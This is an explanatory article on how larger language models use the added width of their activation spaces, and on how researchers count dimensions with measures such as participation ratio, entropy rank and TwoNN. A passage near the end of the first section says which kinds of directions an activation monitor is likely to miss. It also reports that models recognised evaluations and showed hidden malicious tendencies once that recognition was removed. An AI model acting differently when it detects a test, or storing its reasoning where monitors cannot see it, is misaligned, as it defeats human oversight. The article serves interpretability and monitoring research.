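# Where added capacity goes in the activation spaces of larger language models

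## What is an activation space, and what grows in it when a model grows?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, the d numbers in an activation specify a point in a d-dimensional space, which is called the model's activation space.

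Larger models generally use longer lists of numbers for their activations. But researchers find that the number of dimensions in active use grows much more slowly than the lists do, or does not grow at all, so much of the added space is unexplained. This matters in practice because one way to supervise an AI system is to read its activations for signs of deception and other things its text may not show.

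### One token's path

When a language model processes the phrase "The two cats", it looks up the token "cats" in a table called the embedding, which gives a vector of d numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Its length d is the model's width.

Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention heads bring over information from earlier positions, so a head working at "cats" can pick up that "two" came before. The feed-forward part of the layer works on the one position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of D numbers, usually a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to d numbers. D is the hidden width of the feed-forward layer, a separate quantity from d. Both parts add their results to what is already there, so the stream after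 layer ℓ is

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ),

where Δ(ℓ) is everything that layer contributed. After the last layer comes the readout, or unembedding. It holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and the score of token i is the dot product of u(i) with the final stream vector h. The token with the highest score is the model's prediction.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. They expected the channel to be crowded because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons (the entries of its hidden list) as the stream has coordinates. By layer 25, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every coordinate in it. Width should therefore be scarce, so it is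 odd that measurements find so few dimensions in heavy use.

### Directions, variance and features

Suppose a toy model has a width of three, and at some layer it assigns these activations to two English words and their German equivalents:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| cat | (3, 0.5, 0) |
| cats | (3, −0.5, 0) |
| Katze | (−3, 0.5, 0) |
| Katzen | (−3, −0.5, 0) |

A direction is an arrow in this space, such as (1, 0, 0), and an activation's dot product with that arrow gives its position along the direction. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For these four points, it is 9 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second and zero along the third. Principal directions are perpendicular directions ordered by how much activations vary along them, so the first axis is the first principal direction, and it accounts for 97% of the total variance. All four points lie in a two-dimensional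 subspace, the flat sheet of all vectors that combine the first two axes, so the third dimension is unused.

In real models, the principal directions usually combine all the coordinates, and researchers have to compute them from activations on many inputs. But some small subspaces do have a specific function. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that tracks the position of items in a list.

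A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that an activation encodes, often as a direction. The toy model has two features, language and grammatical number. Number accounts for less than 3% of the variance, and keeping only the first principal direction would lose it completely. A probe, which is a small, usually linear classifier trained to detect one property from activations, would recover it without error. Here the probe would learn the weights (0, 1, 0), take their dot product with the activation, and classify positive results as singular and negative ones as plural. Variance measures how far activations move along a direction, which is a poor guide to how much that movement matters.

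Features in large models range from simple to abstract. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give as examples the part of speech of the current word, the length in characters of a line of text, the Golden Gate Bridge, and awareness of being in an evaluation. There is no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions but did not firmly commit to any.

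Their paper is better known for showing that features can outnumber dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network could keep all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap, is called superposition. The overlap can be slight in large spaces, but it is large in two dimensions. Switching on one feature at strength 1 produces false readings, called interference, of about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along each of the other two. A nonlinear step that sets negative and small positive values to zero can remove these errors, as long as few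 features are active together.

### Width, depth and parameter count

"Larger" usually means more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's matrices. A developer can add parameters by raising d or D, stacking more layers, or giving each layer several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. In a standard transformer, only raising d lengthens the vector that passes from layer to layer.

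For a dense model, one that uses all its layers' parameters on every token, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a convenient estimate:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d²

Attention uses four d × d matrices per layer, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part uses one matrix to map from d dimensions up to D and another to map back down. With D = 4d, the standard choice at the time, these add 8d² parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table.

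Width therefore grows far more slowly than parameter count. *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) assumes that developers increase depth in proportion to width, so parameters grow as the cube of width and a model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.2 times as wide. Meta's Llama 3 models come close to this. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The larger model has 2.5 times the layers and four times the squared width, which by the formula gives it ten times the parameters, but its activation space has only twice as many dimensions.

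Many newer models use a gated feed-forward layer with three matrices instead of two, which changes the formula. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) counts the parameters in these models as layers × (4d² + 3dD). In Llama 3 8B, D is 3.5 times d, so the feed-forward count per layer rises from 8d² to 10.5d². The model also shares keys and values among its attention heads, which reduces the attention count from 4d² to 2.5d². These changes happen to nearly cancel, giving a total of 13d² per layer, close to the original 12d². Most of the model's remaining parameters, out of 8 billion, are in the embedding and unembedding tables.

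The formula fails entirely for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few experts and the rest stay out of the computation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models with the same width, 2,880. The smaller has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and the larger has 36 layers with 128 experts each. The feed-forward experts hold 114.7 billion of the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters. That model has more than fourteen times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its residual stream is narrower.

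| Model | Width d | Layers | Routed experts per layer | 12 × layers × d² | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 32 | none | 6.4 billion | 8 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | none | 64 billion | 70 billion |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 126 | none | 406 billion | 405 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 24 | 32 | 2.4 billion | 20.9 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 36 | 128 | 3.6 billion | 116.8 billion |
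| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 384 | 38 billion | 1.6 trillion |

The last row, V4, comes from DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer of large open models. The previous generation, V3, had 671 billion parameters, and *LIMINAL* (2025) lists it with the same 61 layers and the same width of 7,168. The model therefore more than doubled in size while the input to each layer stayed the same length. Unlike V3, V4 carries four parallel copies of the residual stream between layers, 28,672 numbers in all, and each layer takes a weighted mixture of the four as its 7,168-number input. The "width" of such a model could therefore mean either 7,168 or 28,672, so a researcher who counts dimensions has to say which vector they counted.

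Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing a model's width and number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (the error in predicting text) of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, at roughly equal parameter counts. The first model was nearly three times as wide but had no visible advantage, although it also had far fewer layers in which to use the extra width.

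### Where the added room could go

If we widen the toy model from three coordinates to six, activations might spread widely along the new dimensions, as they did along language. The high-variance core, the few principal directions that hold most of the variance, would then grow. Or activations might vary as little along the new dimensions as they did along grammatical number, or even less, which would lengthen the low-variance tail, the many directions that each hold little variance. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) found that mostly the tail grew when they widened the feed-forward layers of small Llama-style models. They varied D and kept d fixed within each model size, so their result does not establish what happens in the residual stream.

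With superposition, features do not each need their own dimension, and a wider space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. A larger model could use its extra width to store more overlapping features, or to store the same ones with less interference. In either case, a count based on variance might hardly change.

The added room could also lie in directions that barely affect the readout. Any part of the final vector that is perpendicular to u(i) has no effect on the score of token i. A direction is unlikely to be perpendicular to u(i) for every token, since gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens and only 2,880 dimensions, but it can have very little effect on the scores of the leading candidates. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, argues from measurements on eighteen models that added width goes into such low-effect directions.

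These four destinations can overlap. A single feature might lie in the low-variance tail, partly share its direction with other features, and barely affect the next token's score. A high-variance feature can also have little effect on the output. In the toy model, language accounts for most of the variance, but the readout could still barely depend on it. Evidence for one destination therefore does little to rule out the others, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

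Where the added capacity goes determines what someone monitoring a model's activations is likely to miss. New high-variance directions would be the easiest to find, because they would show up in an analysis of ordinary inputs. A summary that keeps only the leading directions omits information in the low-variance tail, though a probe may still detect it if the person knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Heavier overlap between features could make a probe for one respond to another and raise false alarms. Directions that barely affect the readout are probably the most difficult case, since later layers could use information stored there while the text gave little sign of it. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" in activations, a sign that the model recognised the test, and removing them sometimes brought out hidden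 malicious tendencies. Their method worked because it could translate those representations into words, which they report it cannot do for most of the model's features.

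## How do researchers count the dimensions a model uses?

Researchers count the dimensions a model uses with several formulas, which can give widely different results for the same activations. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found 19 dimensions by one standard formula and 723 by another for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with a width of 3,584. Most of the formulas use the variances along the principal directions, while others use the distances between neighbouring activations.

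### The covariance spectrum

To get the variances, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and subtracts their mean. For N activations x(1), …, x(N) with mean μ, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) × Σ (x(n) − μ)(x(n) − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix C is a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j measures how strongly coordinates i and j rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues, λ(1) ≥ λ(2) ≥ … ≥ λ(d), are the variances along those directions. The list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum. The toy model of four words has the spectrum 9, 0.25, 0.

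The simplest count is the rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. But a trace of noise makes every eigenvalue slightly positive, so the rank then equals the full width. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give this sensitivity as the reason softer counts became popular. The table shows four common ones, with p(i) as the share of the total variance along direction i.

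| Measure | Formula | What it mainly responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Σ λ)² / Σ λ² = 1 / Σ p² | the high-variance core |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ p ln p) | the core and the tail together |
| Stable rank | Σ λ / λ(1) = 1 / p(1) | the first principal direction |
| Variance threshold | smallest k with p(1) + … + p(k) ≥ 0.9 | the length of the tail |

If m directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the first three measures all equal m. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) therefore treats the participation ratio as a number of equally active dimensions. When the shares are unequal, squaring them makes the large ones dominate. A direction that holds half of the variance contributes 0.25 to Σ p², so the participation ratio cannot exceed 4 however many other directions there are.

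The entropy rank uses a logarithm where the participation ratio uses a square, so many small shares can together contribute a lot. Jha and Reagen call the entropy rank the soft rank and the participation ratio the hard rank. The stable rank depends only on the largest share. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the inverse of the stable rank, p(1), and calls it anisotropy.

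A variance threshold is the easiest measure to explain, but researchers have to choose the threshold. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) recommends one close to 100% and uses the count to follow a model through training. The choice matters even in the toy model, where reaching 90% of the variance takes one direction and reaching 99% takes two. The other three measures give between 1.03 and 1.13 dimensions, so they barely reflect grammatical number.

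### One spectrum, four answers

Suppose a layer has one eigenvalue of 100 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1. The total variance is 200, with half in the first direction and half spread across the other 1,000.

- **Participation ratio:** 200² / (100² + 1,000 × 0.1²) = 40,000 / 10,010, or about 4.
- **Stable rank:** 200 / 100 = 2.
- **Entropy rank:** the first direction has a share of 1/2 and each of the others 1/2,000, which gives exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2,000) = √4,000, or about 63.
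- **90% threshold:** the target is 180. The first direction supplies 100, and it takes 800 of the others to supply the remaining 80, so the count is 801.

Now suppose that a wider model has the same first eigenvalue but splits the same tail variance among 2,000 directions of 0.05 each.

| Measure | 1,000 tail directions | 2,000 tail directions |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 2 |
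| Entropy rank | 63 | 89 |
| 90% threshold | 801 | 1,601 |

The wider model uses no more dimensions than the narrower one by the participation ratio, but twice as many by the variance threshold. Its entropy rank is 41% higher, because doubling the number of tail directions multiplies the rank by 2 raised to the tail's share of the variance, which is one half here. All of these figures are correct, so a claim that the number of used dimensions stays constant as models grow means little without the formula used to count them.

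Rules of thumb for converting one measure into another also fail on spectra like this one. Chun and colleagues cite the finding that if the participation ratio is k, the top k directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance. In the example, the top four explain just over 50%.

Papers that use the same name for a measure may compute it differently. Many call the entropy rank the "effective rank", and some of these, including *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), compute it from singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots shrinks the gap between the first direction and the others from 1,000-fold to about 32-fold, so the other directions count for much more. The two spectra above would then have effective ranks of about 928 and 1,882, compared with 63 and 89.

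Some researchers report fractions instead of counts. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) divide both the participation ratio and the entropy rank by the number of samples or the width, whichever is smaller. With at least 8,192 samples, a participation ratio of 20 becomes 0.49% at a width of 4,096 and half that at a width of 8,192.

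### Curved surfaces and nearest neighbours

All of these measures count straight directions, and activations may lie on something curved. A position on a coiled spring takes only one number, the distance along the wire, but the spring extends in three dimensions. A more extreme case is the curve that sends each number t to the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

As t runs from 0 to 2π, each of the 100 coordinates has a variance of ½, and no two of them are correlated. The participation ratio, entropy rank and stable rank are therefore all 100. But t alone determines every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

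*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) models activations as points on a curved surface. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the surface's estimated intrinsic dimension was only 1–3% of the model's width.

Researchers cannot see the surface, so they infer its dimension from the distances between points. The most common method, TwoNN (short for "two nearest neighbours"), has four steps:

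1. For each activation, measure the distance t(1) to its nearest neighbour and the distance t(2) to its second nearest.
2. Compute the logarithm of the ratio t(2)/t(1).
3. Average these logarithms over all the activations.
4. Divide 1 by the average. The result is the estimated intrinsic dimension.

The method relies on how volume grows with distance. On an m-dimensional surface, the volume within a small radius is proportional to the radius to the power m. If the points are evenly spread at that scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. The chance that it is less than half as far away as the second nearest is then (½)^m, which is 1 in 2 on a line and about 1 in 1,000 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions the two distances are therefore nearly equal, and the log of their ratio is close to zero. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension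 Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives the full derivation, in which the log ratio has a mean of exactly 1/m, so an average of 0.1 indicates ten dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension is sometimes larger than the participation ratio. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, Quemy measured a participation ratio of 1.4 and a TwoNN estimate of 12.7. Two directions accounted for 90% of the variance, but neighbouring activations still differed along about a dozen directions.

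Nearest-neighbour estimates can also be badly wrong, in either direction. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN underestimated the dimension by more as the true dimension rose. Noise causes the opposite error. When Chun and colleagues built a curved surface of known dimension and added random noise to every coordinate, TwoNN gave a dimension that was much too high. Noise pushes points off the surface in all directions, and it matters most at the short distances that TwoNN uses.

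Schulte and Rügamer also prove that standard network layers cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension, because they can stretch distances only by a bounded factor. Yet estimates of it rise through the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, so the estimates are not even a consistently biased version of the true value. They resemble the entropy of the covariance spectrum, which rises and falls at similar depths.

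The estimates can still be informative despite this proof. Strictly speaking, the true intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because texts form a countable set and so do the activations they produce. An estimate from 10,000 prompts describes how those activations are arranged at the scale of the distances between them, but it is a weak basis for saying that one model needs 20 coordinates and another 30.

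### Too few inputs

The number of inputs limits every measure based on the spectrum. Once the mean is subtracted, the covariance matrix of N activations has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. A researcher who records one activation from each of 224 prompts can therefore find at most 223 directions, too few to recover the 801 in the worked example.

The participation ratio comes out too low well before it reaches this limit. Suppose the activations are pure noise with equal variance in all d dimensions, so that the true participation ratio is d. The measured value is about

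N × d / (N + d)

With 224 prompts, the measured count is 212 at a width of 4,096 and 218 at a width of 8,192. The second model uses twice as many dimensions by construction, but the measured count rises by less than 3%. With 100,000 independent samples, the counts would be about 3,935 and 7,572, close to the true ones. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens from a few books would amount to fewer than 100,000 independent samples.

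Chun and colleagues derive a more general rule. When every coordinate of the activation is available, as it is in an open model, the rule becomes

1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true

The formula assumes that the activations have similar lengths and that the numbers involved are large. The bias is small when the true ratio is far below N, the number of prompts. With 224 prompts, a true ratio of 20 would be measured as about 18. But if the true ratio doubled from 200 to 400, the measured ratio would rise only from 106 to 144. Small samples are therefore more likely to hide real growth than to show growth that isn't there, so a flat result from a few hundred prompts is hard to interpret.

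The bias comes from pairing activations with themselves. For centred activations, the participation ratio is the square of their mean squared length, divided by the mean squared dot product between two independently chosen activations. The usual calculation computes the denominator by averaging over all N² pairs, including the N pairs of an activation with itself. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, which is much larger than a typical dot product between different vectors, so these self-pairs inflate the denominator and supply the 1/N in the rule.

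The corrected estimator averages only over combinations of different inputs. Some terms use four inputs at a time because subtracting the mean brings in more of them. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. In a simulation with 50 true dimensions plus noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

Chun and colleagues then tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with a width of 4,096. They took 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese and Kazakh, and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. As they reduced the number of sentences, the usual estimate fell while the corrected one stayed steady. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the usual estimate was far too low at every layer, though it kept the general shape of the curve across layers. Nobody knows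 the true dimensionality of Llama 3, so this test can only show that the corrected estimate is consistent. The evidence that it is accurate comes from the simulation. The correction also cannot recover variation that the sentences don't produce in the activations.

### Outlier coordinates and very large activations

A few extreme activation values can change a dimension count more than doubling the model's width does. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. Outlier coordinates take extreme values on most inputs, and the paper traces those in the last layer to a heuristic for predicting frequent words. Massive activations are huge values that occur only on specific tokens, typically the special token that marks the start of a text.

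Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of an outlier coordinate but leaves its variation. It also leaves massive activations, because a coordinate that is huge on one token and ordinary on the rest has a large variance. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and one token in every thousand has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate. The variance of that coordinate rises to about 1,000. The participation ratio drops from 4,096 to 26 and the entropy rank from 4,096 to about 1,313. The number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variance drops only from 3,687 to 3,587.

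Larger activation values also distort dimension counts based on a variance threshold. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models like this, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds of directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single long vector must have this effect. Let M be the squared length of the start marker's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other activations in the text. Without centring, the first direction's share of the total squared length is at least M/(M + R). If the marker's vector is 100 times as long as each of 999 others, M is 10,000 and R is 999 in the same units, so the share is at least 90.9%. The stable rank is then at most 1.1, whatever the directions of the other 999 vectors.

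Researchers confirmed in Llama 3 8B that the start marker's large activation causes the low count. When they removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the start marker, its activation stayed at most twice as long as those of other tokens, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. A very low count in a middle layer may therefore be poor evidence of how the model represents ordinary words.

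### Which prompts, tokens and layers

The choice of text can reverse a comparison. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using a relative of TwoNN that uses more distant neighbours. With 10,000 examples of each, nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When they limited each sample to 25 words with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

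Their explanation is that activations for the same word cluster together. If the method uses the 128 nearest neighbours and each word has 400 examples, nearly all the neighbours are the same word in other contexts, so the estimate reflects variation among uses of one word. If each word has only ten examples, most neighbours must be other words, and the estimate reflects the spread of the vocabulary. With 10,000 examples and 128 neighbours, the estimate starts to shift from the first to the second at about 78 different words.

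Participation ratios also depend on the prompts. For one part of the residual stream, Guda obtained 28 to 64 dimensions across models on one set of prompts and 33 to 51 on another.

Studies seem to disagree about how dimensionality changes across layers, possibly because they measure different tokens. Two studies used only the last token of each sentence or prompt. Chun and colleagues found that dimensionality in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls, and Schulte and Rügamer found a similar pattern in the entropy of the spectrum. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used every token, including the start marker, and found that entropy collapses in the middle layers of models including Llama 3 8B. The collapse disappeared when they suppressed the marker's massive activation. They also used uncentred activations, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

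The choice of layer matters just as much. Quemy found a participation ratio of 19 in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 1.02 in a middle layer. Comparing the middle layer of one model with the last layer of another could therefore produce almost any trend with model size.

Even two studies that both report on "the last layer" may have measured different vectors, because most models rescale the residual stream just before the readout. Quemy measured GPT-2 small after the rescaling, while *Transformers learn factored representations* uses activations from before it. Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots because the rescaling alters its activations drastically.

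## Does the number of dimensions in use grow with model size?

The answer depends on how dimensions are counted. Measures that give weight to low-variance directions grow roughly in proportion to width in the best available comparisons. The participation ratio seems to grow more slowly, and estimates of intrinsic dimension stay near 20 in models whose widths differ by a factor of nearly three. These results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use.

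### Wider feed-forward layers

Jha and Reagen trained Llama-style models from scratch at three base sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. At each size they built eight versions, with a feed-forward hidden width D of between one and eight times d. They kept d at 512 in the smallest model and 768 in the other two. They recorded the D numbers inside each feed-forward layer after the nonlinear step, and computed the entropy rank and the participation ratio.

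To summarise the trend, they fitted a power law, count ∝ D^β. When D doubles, the count doubles if β is 1, rises by 41% if β is 0.5, and stays the same if β is 0. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains.

| Base model | Entropy rank: β | R² | Participation ratio: β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.68 |
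| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.27 |

By these fits, doubling D multiplies the entropy rank by 1.8 to 2.1 but the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5. In the 250M model, raising D from 768 to 6,144 increased the entropy rank from 221 to 1,777, which is 29% of D in both cases. The participation ratio rose from 20 to 80, but fell from 2.6% to 1.3% of D. Jha and Reagen call this pattern tail-first growth.

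The entropy-rank result is fairly solid, but the participation-ratio fits are poor. The confidence interval for the exponent includes 1 at all three sizes, though only just at 130M, so no single fit rules out proportional growth. At 70M and 250M the interval also includes zero, so those two fits are consistent with no growth as well. The individual counts are erratic too. In the 70M model, the participation ratio was 11 when D equalled d, still 11 when D was six times d, and 48 when D was seven times d. Without that model's two widest versions, the fitted exponent would be slightly negative. The consistency across sizes is better evidence for a gap between the two measures. At all three sizes, an eightfold increase in D raised the entropy rank eight- or ninefold and the participation ratio about fourfold.

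Jha and Reagen suggest that developers gain little from making D more than 2.67 to 4 times d, and could spend the parameters on depth instead. Their results give this advice little support. They base it on an index that combines the two ranks, but the index peaked when D was seven or eight times d in all three models. In the 70M model, it was 90 at seven times d and 24 at four times.

The exponents also depend on the training recipe. The fits above are for models that normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward block, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Normalising after each block lowered the entropy-rank exponent to 0.71 at 70M and 0.82 at 130M. At 250M, this arrangement failed in the wider layers. When D was 2.67 times d, nearly all the variance fell into one or two directions, and perplexity, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, rose from 27 to 1,428. Constraining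 the size of the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 25. So a very low count can be a sign of failed training, and tail-first growth results at least partly from the training recipe.

These counts do not carry over to the residual stream, because each layer's output has only d coordinates. The widest 250M version had an entropy rank of 1,777 inside the feed-forward layer but only 768 coordinates in the stream. Most of the directions in the longer tail therefore cannot reach the rest of the model as separate dimensions, although they can still affect the layer's output.

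The experiment includes only two values of d, and they share only one value of D, 3,072. At that value, the model with the wider stream had an entropy rank of 582, against 344 for the narrower model, and a participation ratio of 25, against 11. But the narrower model reached 955 and 48 at a slightly larger D of 3,584, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of d.

### Intrinsic dimension in small and larger models

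Mabrok estimated the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream itself in three pairs of models, each pair a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The activations came from every token position in Wikipedia passages. Mabrok used both TwoNN and a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which uses more than two neighbours of each point. The peak is the highest estimate at any layer after the embedding.

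| Models | Width | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M → 1.5B | 768 → 1,600 | 19.2 → 20.2 | 23.1 → 27.0 | 11.2 → 14.7 |
| OPT 125M → 1.3B | 768 → 2,048 | 19.5 → 20.9 | 25.0 → 29.1 | 15.4 → 14.2 |
| Pythia 160M → 1B | 768 → 2,048 | 21.7 → 22.1 | 27.0 → 29.8 | 17.4 → 14.1 |

While width at least doubled, the peaks rose by 2–7% with TwoNN and by 10–17% with MLE. Mabrok describes the peaks as remarkably consistent across architectures and sizes, but all six changes were upward. In the last layer, the estimate rose in GPT-2 and fell in the other two families. By these measures, the number of dimensions in use did not grow in proportion to width, but the results are compatible with slow growth in the middle layers.

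The method could also miss some growth. Mabrok had only about 1,800 activations per layer, and TwoNN underestimates high dimensions more than low ones. If a wider model used 60 coordinates and a narrower one used 30, their estimates would probably differ by less than a factor of two.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) covers more models but a narrower range of texts. It estimated intrinsic dimension in 28 open models with widths from 768 to 4,096, using the feed-forward output and the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, where the model has to choose its answer. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37 regardless of the model's size or number of layers. In larger models, the dimension tended to peak at an earlier layer and finish lower.

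Their prompts varied little. Most were multiple-choice questions. Others were sums such as "What is 12 plus 30?", with one number from 0 to 99 and the other from 1 to 50. Each operation allows only 5,000 such prompts, which differ only in the two numbers and all end in the same characters. A larger model may be able to represent many more distinctions, but these prompts do not require them. Adding worked examples to a prompt also tended to lower the estimated intrinsic dimension in the last layer, so the same model can have different intrinsic dimensions for the same task.

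Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Emily Cheng, Corentin Kervadec and Marco Baroni, which found that models adapt faster to texts whose activations have a lower intrinsic dimension. The study treated intrinsic dimension as a property of a text as a particular model represents it, which is still the safest way to interpret these estimates.

In all eight models they tested, including four Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Osman and colleagues found that the number of different final words in a sample affects what the estimate measures. This is a reason not to compare Mabrok's numbers with those of Joshi and colleagues. Comparing two model sizes on identical text should avoid the problem. But an estimate from prompts that all end in the same token measures something different from an estimate from running Wikipedia text, in which most words differ from their neighbours.

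### The rank of the residual stream

The residual stream appears to use almost all of its dimensions when the count gives weight to the tail. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations each from the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream after the layer has added both. They computed the entropy rank from singular values, which gives higher counts than computing it from variances, as Jha and Reagen did. The table shows their results for the middle layer of several models, with the percentage of the width in brackets. The mixed English text includes web pages, code and scientific papers.

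| Model | Text | Width | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M | mixed English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
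| Qwen3-8B | code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

The two Pythia models come closest to a direct test of the effect of width, because they belong to one family and Wang and colleagues measured both on the same collection of text. The larger model is 3.3 times as wide, and its residual stream has 3.5 times the rank, which suggests that the number of dimensions in use grows at least in proportion to width. This is only one pair of models, but the sample is large enough that sampling error is not a serious concern. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for Llama 3.1 8B's attention output on five separate samples, the ranks varied by less than 0.1%.

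Mabrok's study also includes Pythia-160M and reports a peak intrinsic dimension of 21.7 for its residual stream, compared with a rank of about 662 in the other study. Both figures can be right, because nearest-neighbour methods estimate dimension within small regions, while the rank describes the whole set of activations.

A hypothetical model might deal with 20 subjects and give each one its own 20 dimensions. An activation's nearest neighbours would usually concern the same subject, so the intrinsic dimension would be about 20, while the rank over all the subjects would be about 400. If a wider model covered 40 subjects in the same way, its rank would double to about 800 and its intrinsic dimension would still be about 20. A single curved surface that bends through many dimensions could also combine a high rank with a low intrinsic dimension. Nobody has shown that real models grow in either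 way, but an intrinsic dimension that stays flat is compatible with a model that uses all of its added width.

### What attention adds to the stream

Attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, Wang and colleagues found a rank of about 2,500 for the attention output and 3,600 for the residual stream. They kept only the leading directions of each and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0% is performance with that activation set to zero and 100% is normal performance. Reaching 99% on this scale required 39% of the directions for the attention output and 97% for the residual stream.

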